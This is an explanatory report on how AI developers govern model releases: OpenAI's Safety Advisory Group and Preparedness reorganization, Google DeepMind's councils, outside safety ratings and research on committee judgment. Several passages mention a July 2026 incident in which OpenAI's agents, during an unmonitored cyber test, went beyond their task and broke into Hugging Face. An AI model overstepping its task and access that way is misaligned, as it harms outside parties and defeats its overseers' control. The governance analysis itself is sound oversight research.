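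The Preparedness team's management had been unsettled for two years. OpenAI reassigned its first head, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024. Two executives then oversaw the work until one left the company and the other moved to recruiting, SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025. At that time, OpenAI was offering a base salary of $550,000 for a new head, who would run the tests, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards. The SAG continued its reviews during this period and issued its finding on gpt-oss, so it can evidently work without a stable Preparedness manager.

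The new arrangement may also have changed the hierarchy less than the word "disbanded" suggests. The head of preparedness was to work within OpenAI's Safety Systems organization, which Jain leads. If that post no longer exists, the specialists may just have one fewer manager between them and her.

#### What the change means for the group

Separate specialists can write the reports that version 2 requires just as well as a single team could, so the SAG can keep its formal role and paperwork after the change.

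Separate groups could lose a common standard. For example, the cyber specialists might treat a doubtful test result as a sign that a model has reached High, while the biologists wait for stronger evidence. A single team would probably notice the difference before its report went out. With separate groups, the SAG or Jain has to notice it, and committee members may see only the finished reports.

Some risks also span several subjects. The July attack happened during a cyber test, but the agents' willingness to go beyond their task was an alignment problem. OpenAI concluded that such incidents can require experts from several teams. Dividing the work by subject seems an odd response to that conclusion, although the purpose may have been different. According to The Next Web, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

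The record since July is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's August warning about Astra relied on results only a few days old, so evidence about cyber abilities was still reaching decision-makers quickly after the reported reorganization. But Astra was the company's most important new model and had everyone's attention. A less prominent model with doubtful results in two areas would be a better test of the new arrangement.

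All three leaders now communicate with the rest of the company through Jain. Anyone in that position could remove a recommendation before others see it, as a Google director reportedly did with her reviewers' recommendation in the Bard assessment. The reorganization did not create this risk, since a head of Preparedness could have done the same, but OpenAI could reduce it by letting each leader send a report directly to the SAG.

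### Google's responsibility team

In late August, DIGITIMES reported that Google would keep a responsibility team of roughly 90 people together but move it from DeepMind to global affairs in early September. The move would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

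Moving to global affairs could make reviewers more or less independent. They no longer answer to the executives who build Gemini, so they may feel less pressure over launch dates. The European code calls for a similar separation. But global affairs also represents Google to governments, which gives it a reason to prefer good news, since a report that Gemini is dangerous could support demands for regulation. Reviewers may therefore feel more pressure over what the company tells the public.

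The concern about access is harder to answer. People who work beside model developers hear about unexpected results and changes of plan before anyone writes them down. After a transfer, they may hear about them only if they know what to ask for. Google could preserve much of their access by giving them a written right to see models, test results and internal discussions, as OpenAI has done to some extent for its outside assessors.

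#### Effects on the councils

Before the transfer, DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team supported both the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI Safety Council. The 90 people transferred probably include at least some of that team, though this is inferred from the team's name and subject. If so, the transfer moved part of the support for both councils out of DeepMind.

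The RSC's published remit would not need to change, because it does not require the supporting staff to work for DeepMind. But the council might have to compete with global affairs for their time. If the staff had to choose between examining an early version of a model for the council and preparing evidence for a legislative hearing, their new managers would probably make the final decision.

The transfer's effect on the RSC depends largely on Helen King, whom Google DeepMind had earlier named as co-chair. If she moved to global affairs with the team, the council gained a link to the people who supply its evidence, but one of its co-chairs was now outside DeepMind. If she stayed, she could lead the council's discussions but might no longer direct the people who prepare its papers. In either case, Lila Ibrahim, the other co-chair, would more naturally hold authority within DeepMind, as long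 as she remains chief operating officer.

#### The change at the top of DeepMind

A few weeks before the planned transfer, Alphabet changed DeepMind's leadership. Co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running the division and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer and chief AI architect, took over its operations, including the development of Gemini.

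This matters because an advisory council's influence depends on the executive it advises. Hassabis is one of the founders who reportedly spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Kavukcuoglu comes from the technical side of model building, so he should understand the RSC's evidence well, but he also has a strong interest in the product's progress. Hassabis was responsible for Gemini too, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. He may still influence safety decisions as chair, although he said the new role would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and science.

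Google does not publish who receives the RSC's recommendations. If they go to the head of the division, a new person now receives them. The leadership change may matter less if they go to the Launch Review forum.

### What is documented and what is inferred

The evidence is much better for the changes to teams and tests than for their effects on committees.

| Event | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
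| Hugging Face incident | The test ran without production safeguards or monitoring, and OpenAI planned a SAG review afterwards | The SAG did not have to review the test beforehand |
| Preparedness team | Separate leaders for three subjects report to the head of safety | The SAG may find it harder to compare risks across subjects |
| Google transfer | Google planned to move about 90 people, and some staff objected | The RSC may have less control over the people who supply its evidence |
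| DeepMind leadership | Kavukcuoglu runs the division, and Hassabis is its chair | The RSC may be advising an executive who is closer to the product |

The specialists apparently kept their jobs in both reorganizations, so a count of safety staff would show little change. A list of committees would not show much either. An outsider would need to know who compiles a council's papers, who can change them, and whether the people who write them can speak to the council directly.

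A company could make such changes easier to see by naming in its rules the team that supplies evidence. OpenAI did this in the beta version of its framework, which required the Preparedness team to report to the SAG every month. If OpenAI had closed the team under that version, it would have had to amend the rules or break them. Version 2 is more specific about what the reports contain than about who prepares them, so OpenAI can reorganize without amending it. Google has even more freedom because the current version of its safety framework does not name the councils.

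## What interviews, expert surveys and outside ratings have found

Well before 2026, ethics staff at technology companies told researchers about late reviews, pressure to launch on time, and reorganizations that disrupted reviewers' work. Their accounts show how ordinary reviewers experienced the process, which company policies and publicized disputes rarely show. Other outside evidence comes from a 2023 survey of experts and from groups that rate developers' safety policies.

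### Interviews with ethics staff

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of nondisclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. They changed the interviewees' names. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

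Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing to help in principle, but difficulties began when an ethics recommendation threatened a launch date. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a major change would mean a delay. Reviews went better when they started at the design stage. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, recalled "pressure to get this thing out" but no hostility to her suggestions.

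Because the staff had little formal authority, they depended on personal influence. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure the right people were there when he presented his results. Ayesha needed help from engineers but had to avoid asking so often that she annoyed them. A sympathetic team might act on a recommendation that an indifferent one would ignore. Reorganizations could break up the relationships they relied on, and James, an intern, had three bosses in three months.

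The companies' targets also made the reviewers' work harder. Teams had goals for revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of an ethics review were hard to measure. James's group tried to prove that a platform would lose more money by ignoring harm than by slowing its users down, but he never saw evidence strong enough to prove it. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness wanted to know whether they had to score 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no clear answer.

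Reviewers could also put their careers at risk. Dave started the ethics work at one company but left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel launches. He had no protection if they objected, and he thought people in such jobs were often too junior to make those decisions.

A safety council could solve some of these problems. If a company requires a report before every release, reviewers don't need to know the right person on the product team. Senior committee members are harder to ignore than a junior specialist, and with capability thresholds, engineers know the standard in advance. But a compulsory review can still come too late, as the hurried tests of GPT-4o showed, and senior members may have launch targets to meet.

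The study is now mainly useful as history, because the research predates OpenAI's SAG and the interviewees talked mostly about fairness and similar harms rather than biological weapons or loss of control. The sample could be biased in either direction. People with complaints may have been more eager to talk, but nondisclosure agreements may have silenced those with the most serious ones.

The researchers also interviewed four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and Siva, a director whose job did not directly involve ethics. Siva said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that small teams could not audit every product. His point about team size is reasonable and is one argument for sending only the riskiest models to a committee. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. According to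 the researchers, however, academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked practitioners which company structures helped or hindered their work and what they would like to have instead. Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied staff they called "ethics owners". According to Ali and colleagues' summary, that study found that many of the obstacles to this work came from beliefs common in the industry, such as faith in technical solutions and in markets. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Those auditors did not sit on safety councils, but their answers show that a company with a reviewer may still not follow the advice.

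### The 2023 expert survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 92 people invited between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 replied. About half worked at AI developers, and most of the others were in universities, think tanks or nonprofit groups. Twenty of the survey's 50 statements were optional, so some have fewer answers.

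The table gives the results that bear most closely on committees. "Agreed" combines those who agreed somewhat and those who agreed strongly.

| Practice | Agreed | Did not know | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review research internally for possible harm before publishing it | 98.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Explain publicly how the company makes high-stakes decisions about models | 86.8% | 2.6% | 38 |
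| Have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board | 86.3% | 0% | 51 |
| Have at least two people make critical decisions about development and deployment | 84.2% | 7.9% | 38 |
| Have a risk committee on the board | 81.1% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Have a chief risk officer | 78.9% | 10.5% | 38 |
| Treat internal deployment much like external deployment | 77.8% | 2.8% | 36 |

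The 98 percent figure concerns the danger of publishing research, such as a drug-discovery method that someone could use to design a chemical weapon, so it does not measure support for a committee that reviews model releases.

None of the 50 statements was about whether a company should have a staff committee like the SAG. When the researchers asked what was missing from the list, two respondents suggested some kind of internal review board. Another suggested controls to stop any one person or group from deploying a system that the company's governance bodies had found potentially harmful. Such controls would end the chief executive's power to reject the SAG's advice, but the other respondents did not vote on them.

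Of the survey's statements, the one about having at least two decision-makers is closest to OpenAI's arrangement, but it fits Anthropic's pairing of the chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer better. The statement does not require the decision-makers to be independent of each other, so a chief executive and a loyal deputy would satisfy it.

Uncertainty explains much of the lower support for a board risk committee. Four of the 37 respondents did not know whether companies should have one. Of the other 33, 30 agreed that they should and one was neutral.

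On a scale from −2 to 2, staff at AI developers gave the board committee an average of 1.61, and academics gave it 1.00. For internal audit, the averages were 1.12 from developers' staff and 1.73 from academics. The groups were small and the researchers found no statistically significant differences on any single statement, so these averages don't show that company staff prefer oversight by directors to oversight by internal auditors.

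The high agreement throughout the survey deserves some caution. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording encouraged it. The statement about a risk committee, for example, left out what the committee would cost, what it could veto and how long it might delay a release. The researchers also chose whom to survey and acknowledge that they probably favored people they knew of. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic and none listed OpenAI, although some OpenAI staff may have answered anonymously.

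In 2023 the researchers found no public sign that the leading developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. OpenAI has since created its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has an officer with several of a chief risk officer's duties. The experts surveyed liked the general idea of such structures, but they answered before these examples existed, so the survey cannot show whether they would approve of the versions the companies chose.

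### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected public documents and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

The institute arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert graded the companies in some of the domains, giving each company one letter per domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers and averaged them. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D.

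No company did better than a C+ overall. In the previous edition, the companies fell "far short of emerging global standards", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). The letter grades are less precise than they look, since in July 2026 the institute gave OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in the text for the same score of 2.28.

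#### Where committees count

Most of the facts about committees are in the Safety Frameworks domain, where "risk governance" is one of four indicators. The Governance and Accountability domain also has four indicators, but three concern whistleblowing and the other concerns a company's legal structure and mission.

A company's safety committee does not receive a separate grade. It is assessed under risk governance, along with audit and safety culture. If an expert weighted all four framework indicators equally, risk governance would account for about 4 percent of the overall score, and committees for less than that.

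The table summarizes what the institute showed the experts about the three leading developers, with the grades they gave.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, after advice from the SAG | No body identified |
| Advice and challenge | Responsible Scaling Officer | SAG | No risk officer or specific advisory committee |
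| Audit | Outside review of procedure about once a year | Independent audits of security controls | None described |
| Oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve some reports | Safety and Security Committee | No board risk committee named |
| Safety Frameworks grade | B- | C+ | C |
| Governance and Accountability grade | B | C | C- |

#### Why the grades differ

Anthropic did best on safety frameworks largely because its documents were the most detailed. The panel liked its definitions, thresholds, named officer and outside reviews, but criticized it for dropping its commitment to pause. One expert thought this had weakened safety frameworks across the industry.

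The panel objected to OpenAI's rule that leaders may override its Safety Advisory Group, and to the company's willingness to adjust safeguards in response to competitors. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the power to override. The institute also writes that it remains unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without top executives' support, and it recommends a clear decision-maker, an executive risk officer and an independent audit there.

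These criticisms treat different arrangements somewhat unevenly. OpenAI has a committee and admits that its leaders can ignore the committee's advice. At Anthropic, no comparable staff committee has a role in approving Risk Reports, so executives have no committee recommendation to override. The apparent power of Anthropic's officer to block a report is an advantage, but a company should not get a better grade just because its executives have no committee advice to overrule.

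The gap on governance has more to do with whistleblowing. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblower policies, while Google DeepMind gave the institute details of its own policy. The experts marked some companies down for their conduct, citing an alleged firing at OpenAI and complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. These grades are relevant to safety councils because employees need protection to report that executives have ignored a committee, but they don't show how a council judges evidence.

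Two lower-ranked companies show how much naming a clear decision-maker can raise a grade. Meta received a C- for its framework. The 2025 version did not name decision-makers. Under the April 2026 version, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether a model needs more tests or better safeguards, and the chief AI officer must approve its deployment. xAI received a D, and the panel found no defined decision-maker or advisory body in its policy.

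### SaferAI's ratings and METR's comparison

SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, rates developers on how well their published policies identify and control risks. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. It rated no company's risk management better than "weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google had scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments.

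SaferAI ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the *AI Safety Index* panel graded Google DeepMind's framework higher. Different people did the scoring, and both companies had changed their policies by the time the panel graded them. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

The two schemes are not independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and also received evidence from SaferAI, although its own panel does the grading. A fact that SaferAI missed could therefore be missing from both. Two of the panel's seven members, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, also responded to the 2023 survey. Agreement among all three sources on clear responsibility and independent checks thus partly reflects the views of the same small field.

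METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies without ranking the companies. It includes G42, Microsoft and Amazon, which the *AI Safety Index* leaves out. METR is closely involved in the subject, having introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, so it predates Anthropic's Risk Reports and Google's removal of its councils' names.

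### Grounds for objecting to the ratings

OpenAI could answer the recommendation on overrides with its argument against filibusters. The panel could reply that the danger of delay is a better reason for a deadline on the group's advice than for a right to reject that advice.

Google DeepMind has a stronger complaint about the *AI Safety Index*, which lists no decision-making body for the company and relies on the Frontier Safety Framework for its entry on decision-making. That entry omits the Launch Review forum, which Google had named in its *Progress Report* months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. It also splits the Responsibility and Safety Council into two bodies, apparently because someone misread the "and" in the council's name.

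These mistakes probably did not change the grade much, because Google discloses so little about the forum. But they show how easily a rater can miss a committee when a company spreads its disclosures over several documents. Google could prevent such mistakes by naming the forum in the framework.

Chinese companies could object to what the institute left out. Its summary of Chinese rules on risk governance omits the 2023 measures that require ethics committees for some AI research. The entries on advice and oversight for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud read "Not applicable" because they have not published safety frameworks. If one of these companies had a committee with outside members and a two-thirds voting rule, the experts would not learn of it from those entries.

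A company might also dispute some of the indicators behind the overall score. It can earn credit for completing the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but a developer could reasonably have a good safety committee and oppose such a ban. These indicators belong to the Information Sharing domain, so they affect the overall grade but not the grade for safety frameworks.

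### What published documents cannot measure

Outside raters largely have to rely on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it generally has to assume official reports are true. These limits especially affect ratings of committees, which do most of their work in private.

Suppose one company publishes ten pages on its safety council, including its members and procedures, but the council approves every model after a short meeting. Another company publishes one vague paragraph, but its council regularly delays releases and sends back weak evidence. The first company would probably get the better grade. Raters could defend giving it some credit because outsiders can hold a company to a published rule, but they would be wrong to conclude that its council was more effective.

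An older assessment shows the same difficulty. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored AI companies' answers to the British government. It gave Google DeepMind 75 percent, taking off points because the company was still preparing its policy on increasingly capable models. That was reasonable, but a company with a strict policy that it kept private could have lost the same points. The center also complained that Anthropic had spread its answers over several web pages, which made them harder to analyze.

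OpenAI's accident in July 2026 is a rough test of the *AI Safety Index*. The index's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a wide range of tests and used outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The accident does not prove the ranking wrong, because a company can test its models widely and still run one test without enough protection.

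The panel had noticed a related weakness. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute urged it to assess internal risks sooner. The comments therefore provided more information about OpenAI's weak points than the grade did.

The most useful missing information about safety councils would be a record of disagreements. If OpenAI disclosed how many recommendations the SAG had made and how many the company's leaders had rejected, raters could begin to judge whether the power to override matters in practice. Few rejections could mean that leaders listen to the group, or that its members avoid giving advice that leaders would reject. Raters would also need to know how often the group had asked for more tests, stronger safeguards or a delay.

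## Theory and experiments on how committees judge

AI developers publish no record of disagreements on their safety councils, but researchers have studied how other committees reach decisions. Groups often do better than individuals when everyone has the same evidence, but they often miss the right answer when the important facts are divided among the members, as is likely on a council drawn from several departments.

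### Five design choices

In their paper on ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues identify five main choices that affect how well a board reduces the risks of AI. The table applies these choices to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC).

| Choice | SAG | RSC |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Judges models' capabilities and safeguards; oversees adherence to the Preparedness Framework | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles |
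| Legal structure | Internal | Internal |
| Membership | Leadership appoints members for one year and does not name them | Senior leaders rotate; Google DeepMind names the co-chairs |
| Decisions | The chair decides for the group; leadership may reject the advice | Makes recommendations; no published voting rule |
| Resources | Staff reports, further tests and optional outside opinions | Assessments by a safety team and the developers, sometimes with outside experts |

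Adding a committee may lead staff to check their own work less carefully, because they expect the committee to catch their mistakes. Schuett and colleagues suggest telling everyone clearly what the committee will and will not do. OpenAI publishes which reports the SAG receives, but not how closely its members examine the test data behind them.

Members of an internal committee know the company and can ask colleagues for information informally. They cannot enforce their advice, so their last resort is to resign. Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, quit in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations were public and effectively ended the board. By contrast, a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could resign in protest without anyone outside the company noticing.

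Schuett and colleagues would let a company remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking a code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member made. OpenAI's one-year terms offer no such protection. They also point out that senior members can get information and influence decisions more easily but have little time. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, which would be far too few for a committee that reviews every frontier model. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes how many hours its members spend on this work.

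A committee also needs reliable information. Managers might send papers late or bury an important result in a long document, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to combine several sources and check them against one another. OpenAI's SAG, for example, may ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence, which then becomes part of the analysis it considers.

These suggestions come from reasoning, not experiments. Schuett and colleagues think most design choices depend on the company, and that a board's value depends mostly on whether its members are able and willing to do the job.

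### The arithmetic of voting

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgment. Suppose five reviewers judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

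The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five reviewers are right. They sum to about 84 percent, compared with 70 percent for a single reviewer.

The reviewers at an AI developer usually read the same report, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half the time all five simply rely on one report, which is itself right 70 percent of the time. In those cases they vote as one person, and the overall figure falls to about 77 percent:

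0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.77

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single reviewer. If five reviewers judge independently but each is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because they all want the launch to go ahead, the majority is right about 32 percent of the time.

The voting rule matters too, because a committee can err by approving a model with inadequate safeguards or by holding back one that is safe enough. The next table uses the same five reviewers, each right 70 percent of the time about both kinds of model. The last column again assumes that all five rely on the shared report half the time.

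| Rule for approval | Unsafe models approved | Safe models held back | Unsafe models approved, with a shared report half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three of five must agree | 16% | 16% | 23% |
| Four of five must agree | 3% | 47% | 17% |
| All five must agree | 0.2% | 83% | 15% |

A rule that lets any member block a release appears to stop almost all unsafe models, but only if the members judge independently. When they rely on the same report, the share of unsafe models that get through rises from 0.2 percent to 15 percent. OpenAI's planned reviews of training runs would give several senior leaders a veto, so the dissent report, with its separate estimate of the risk, could matter as much as the veto.

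The strict rules also hold back many safe models. That may be acceptable when a mistake could kill thousands of people, especially if holding a model back means another month of tests rather than cancellation. But executives would soon stop listening to an advisory committee that objected to most safe models.

None of these voting rules applies to the SAG, because its chair makes any final decision the group needs. A chair who is right 70 percent of the time and ignores the other members will be no more accurate in a larger group. The other members can improve the decisions only through what the chair learns from them. The chair could ask for everyone's view and follow the majority, but OpenAI does not require this.

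### Facts that only one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus tested how well groups share information. Groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student body president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every student read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose that candidate.

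In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's good qualities. Together, the four students still had all the facts, but only about 18 percent of these groups chose the best candidate. The students mostly discussed facts they all already knew and points that supported their first impressions. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best choice becomes clear only when members combine what they know.

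Later experiments found the same problem. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also mentioned much more of the information their members shared than of the information they didn't. Those that discussed more of the unshared information made better decisions.

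A release review could easily contain a hidden profile. For example, a biologist on the committee might know that a model sometimes answers one rare kind of dangerous question, while a security engineer knows that the monitors often miss short conversations. Neither fact seems alarming alone, but together they mean that someone could misuse the model undetected. If the members spend the meeting discussing the summary they have all read, they may never combine the two. Including people from several departments makes a committee more likely to have the facts it needs, but the experiments suggest that members will not reliably share them unless asked.

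Student groups differ from the SAG in ways that probably make them worse at this. The students usually had one short discussion and could not gather more evidence, and the researchers had arranged the facts to mislead them. Members of the SAG have relevant expertise, probably know what their colleagues specialize in, and can postpone a conclusion until they have more test results. But SAG members might delay their boss's product, a pressure the students did not face. The experiments therefore show a weakness that committees should guard against, but they do not measure how often committees fail.

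As an easy precaution, each member could write down their view before the meeting, along with any relevant fact missing from the report. The chair would then see information that might not come up in discussion. Members would also have to form an opinion before hearing what the most senior person thinks.

#### Groups that share the same evidence

Blinder and Morgan reached a more favorable conclusion about groups in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2005). They gave Princeton students two tasks, which the students did alone in some rounds and in groups of five in others. In one task, students watched a computer draw colored balls and had to detect when the mix of colors had changed, and in which direction. In the other, they set interest rates for a simulated economy and tried to keep inflation and unemployment near their targets after an unannounced disturbance.

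The groups did better on average in both tasks and took no longer to decide. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority did not significantly change their speed. In a later study, *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan found that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. This gives little support to the idea that a committee needs a powerful chair to judge well.

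These results don't contradict the hidden-profile studies, because everyone in Blinder and Morgan's groups saw the same data. A group may correct its members' reasoning about shared evidence well and still fail to bring out facts that only one member knows. The tasks also had correct answers, and the students could learn from repeated attempts, whereas an AI committee may never find out whether a decision was right, particularly if it held back a model that would have done no harm.

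Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much data the students waited for, not by elapsed time. They did not test how long it takes to gather busy executives or repeat a week of safety tests, so their result on speed seems to be only limited evidence against OpenAI's worry that the SAG could hold up a decision.

### Different verdicts on the same study

Research ethics boards resemble safety councils more closely than student groups do, because their members are professionals who review a written proposal, judge its risks and can ask for changes. In *Impact of Variation in Institutional Review Board Practice on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues described seeking approval for one study of medical care at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review,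 and one rejected it as too risky.

Goldman and Katz found similar differences in an earlier test, *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982). They sent the same three deliberately flawed medical proposals to boards at major American universities. The boards applied ethical and scientific standards inconsistently.

Some of this variation may have been reasonable, since hospitals have different patients and local rules. But those differences seem unlikely to explain why one site required no review of an observational study that another judged too dangerous to conduct, so the decisions must have depended partly on who made them.

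Only one group normally reviews each model at an AI developer, so nobody can observe this kind of variation there. OpenAI's capability thresholds may make its judgments more consistent, but members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) still have to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Ethics boards disagreed even though they worked under the same federal regulations, so two groups of SAG members could probably disagree too. The SAG's membership can change every year, and its standard could change with it even if the rules stay the same.

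A company could measure how much a decision depends on who reviews the case by giving an old case file to a second group of qualified staff without telling them the outcome. A different conclusion would not necessarily mean the original decision was wrong, but executives would have reason to be less confident in it. The comparison with ethics boards is limited because those boards see many routine proposals and usually include someone from outside the institution, while AI committees handle fewer cases, some involving abilities that no earlier model had.

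### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when a launch date is close and the evidence is uncertain. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against the next day's launch. They feared rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly in the cold, and did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

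According to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA managers challenged the Thiokol engineers' data. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation not to launch, over the engineers' objections. A seal failed the next day, and all seven people on board died.

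Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that his side had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". In a normal review, he said, those who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on which side has to prove its case, so under the usual rule the shuttle would have stayed on the ground.

The engineers also failed to present their best evidence. They discussed only the earlier flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission also counted the flights without damage and found that all four of the coldest launches had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. Someone without a stake in the schedule might have asked about the flights without damage.

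The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' original advice. Google's executives reportedly did not know about two reviewers' recommendation on Bard, after a manager removed it from the risk assessment.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal because earlier flights had survived them. Managers then judged the engineers' incomplete data by the strict technical standards they usually applied. In her view, they had not knowingly taken a reckless gamble. If she is right, honest managers who follow their company's procedures could make the same mistake. An AI developer, for example, might accept slightly weaker monitoring with each release because nothing went wrong the last time.

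OpenAI's written rules rightly put the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. The SAG can recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has treated several models as dangerous because it could not rule out that they were. The burden may still shift in practice once leaders have announced a launch date, as it seems to have done with GPT-4o.

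Challenger is one case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Launches that went well despite similar objections get far less attention. Unlike NASA, AI developers can release a model to a few customers and withdraw it if problems appear. That is of little use once a company has published a model's weights or if the first serious failure is catastrophic.

### Three lines of defense

Thiokol's managers had a customer to satisfy and also judged the objection to the launch. Banks and many other companies try to separate such roles with a system called the three lines of defense. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied it to AI companies:

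- **Risk owners** do the research, build the products and manage the risks these create. The executives in charge of research and product development have the final responsibility.
- **Risk monitors** help the owners with expertise and challenge their work. They include risk managers and often lawyers and compliance staff.
- **Auditors** check both groups and report to the board of directors. They can give advice as well, but they are independent of management.

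A committee of executives is hard to classify in this system. In his discussion of legal departments, Schuett counts lawyers as risk monitors if they only advise, but as risk owners if they are responsible for making sure the company complies. By that test, the SAG is a risk monitor because it advises, and the chief executive is a risk owner because he decides. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum would be a risk owner because it approves releases.

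DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chairs its Responsibility and Safety Council, so someone who helps run the company also leads the group that challenges its projects. On a committee of research and product heads, the people responsible for the risks would be reviewing one another, whatever they were called in its remit. They would understand the models well, but each would know that a colleague might soon review their project.

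Schuett thinks an ethics board could take on some of a company's auditing duties if it were independent of management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not independent, because leadership appoints its members and receives its recommendations. The group also approves the threat models that shape later tests, so if it audited how well OpenAI's framework was working, it would be judging its own decisions.

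Schuett cites critics of the system who say that risk monitors are often too close to the people they monitor, may lack the skill to challenge them, and see only what the owners choose to show them. Several layers can also create false confidence, because each group may assume that another has caught the problem.

There is also no good evidence that the whole system reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it worked. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent said their companies used it, but its popularity could reflect habit and pressure from regulators. Asking who owns, monitors and audits a risk is still useful for finding conflicts of interest.

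### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors are company employees who report to the board of directors instead of senior management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies need them because directors depend heavily on what executives tell them. An internal auditor can tell the board whether to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how serious the risks are.

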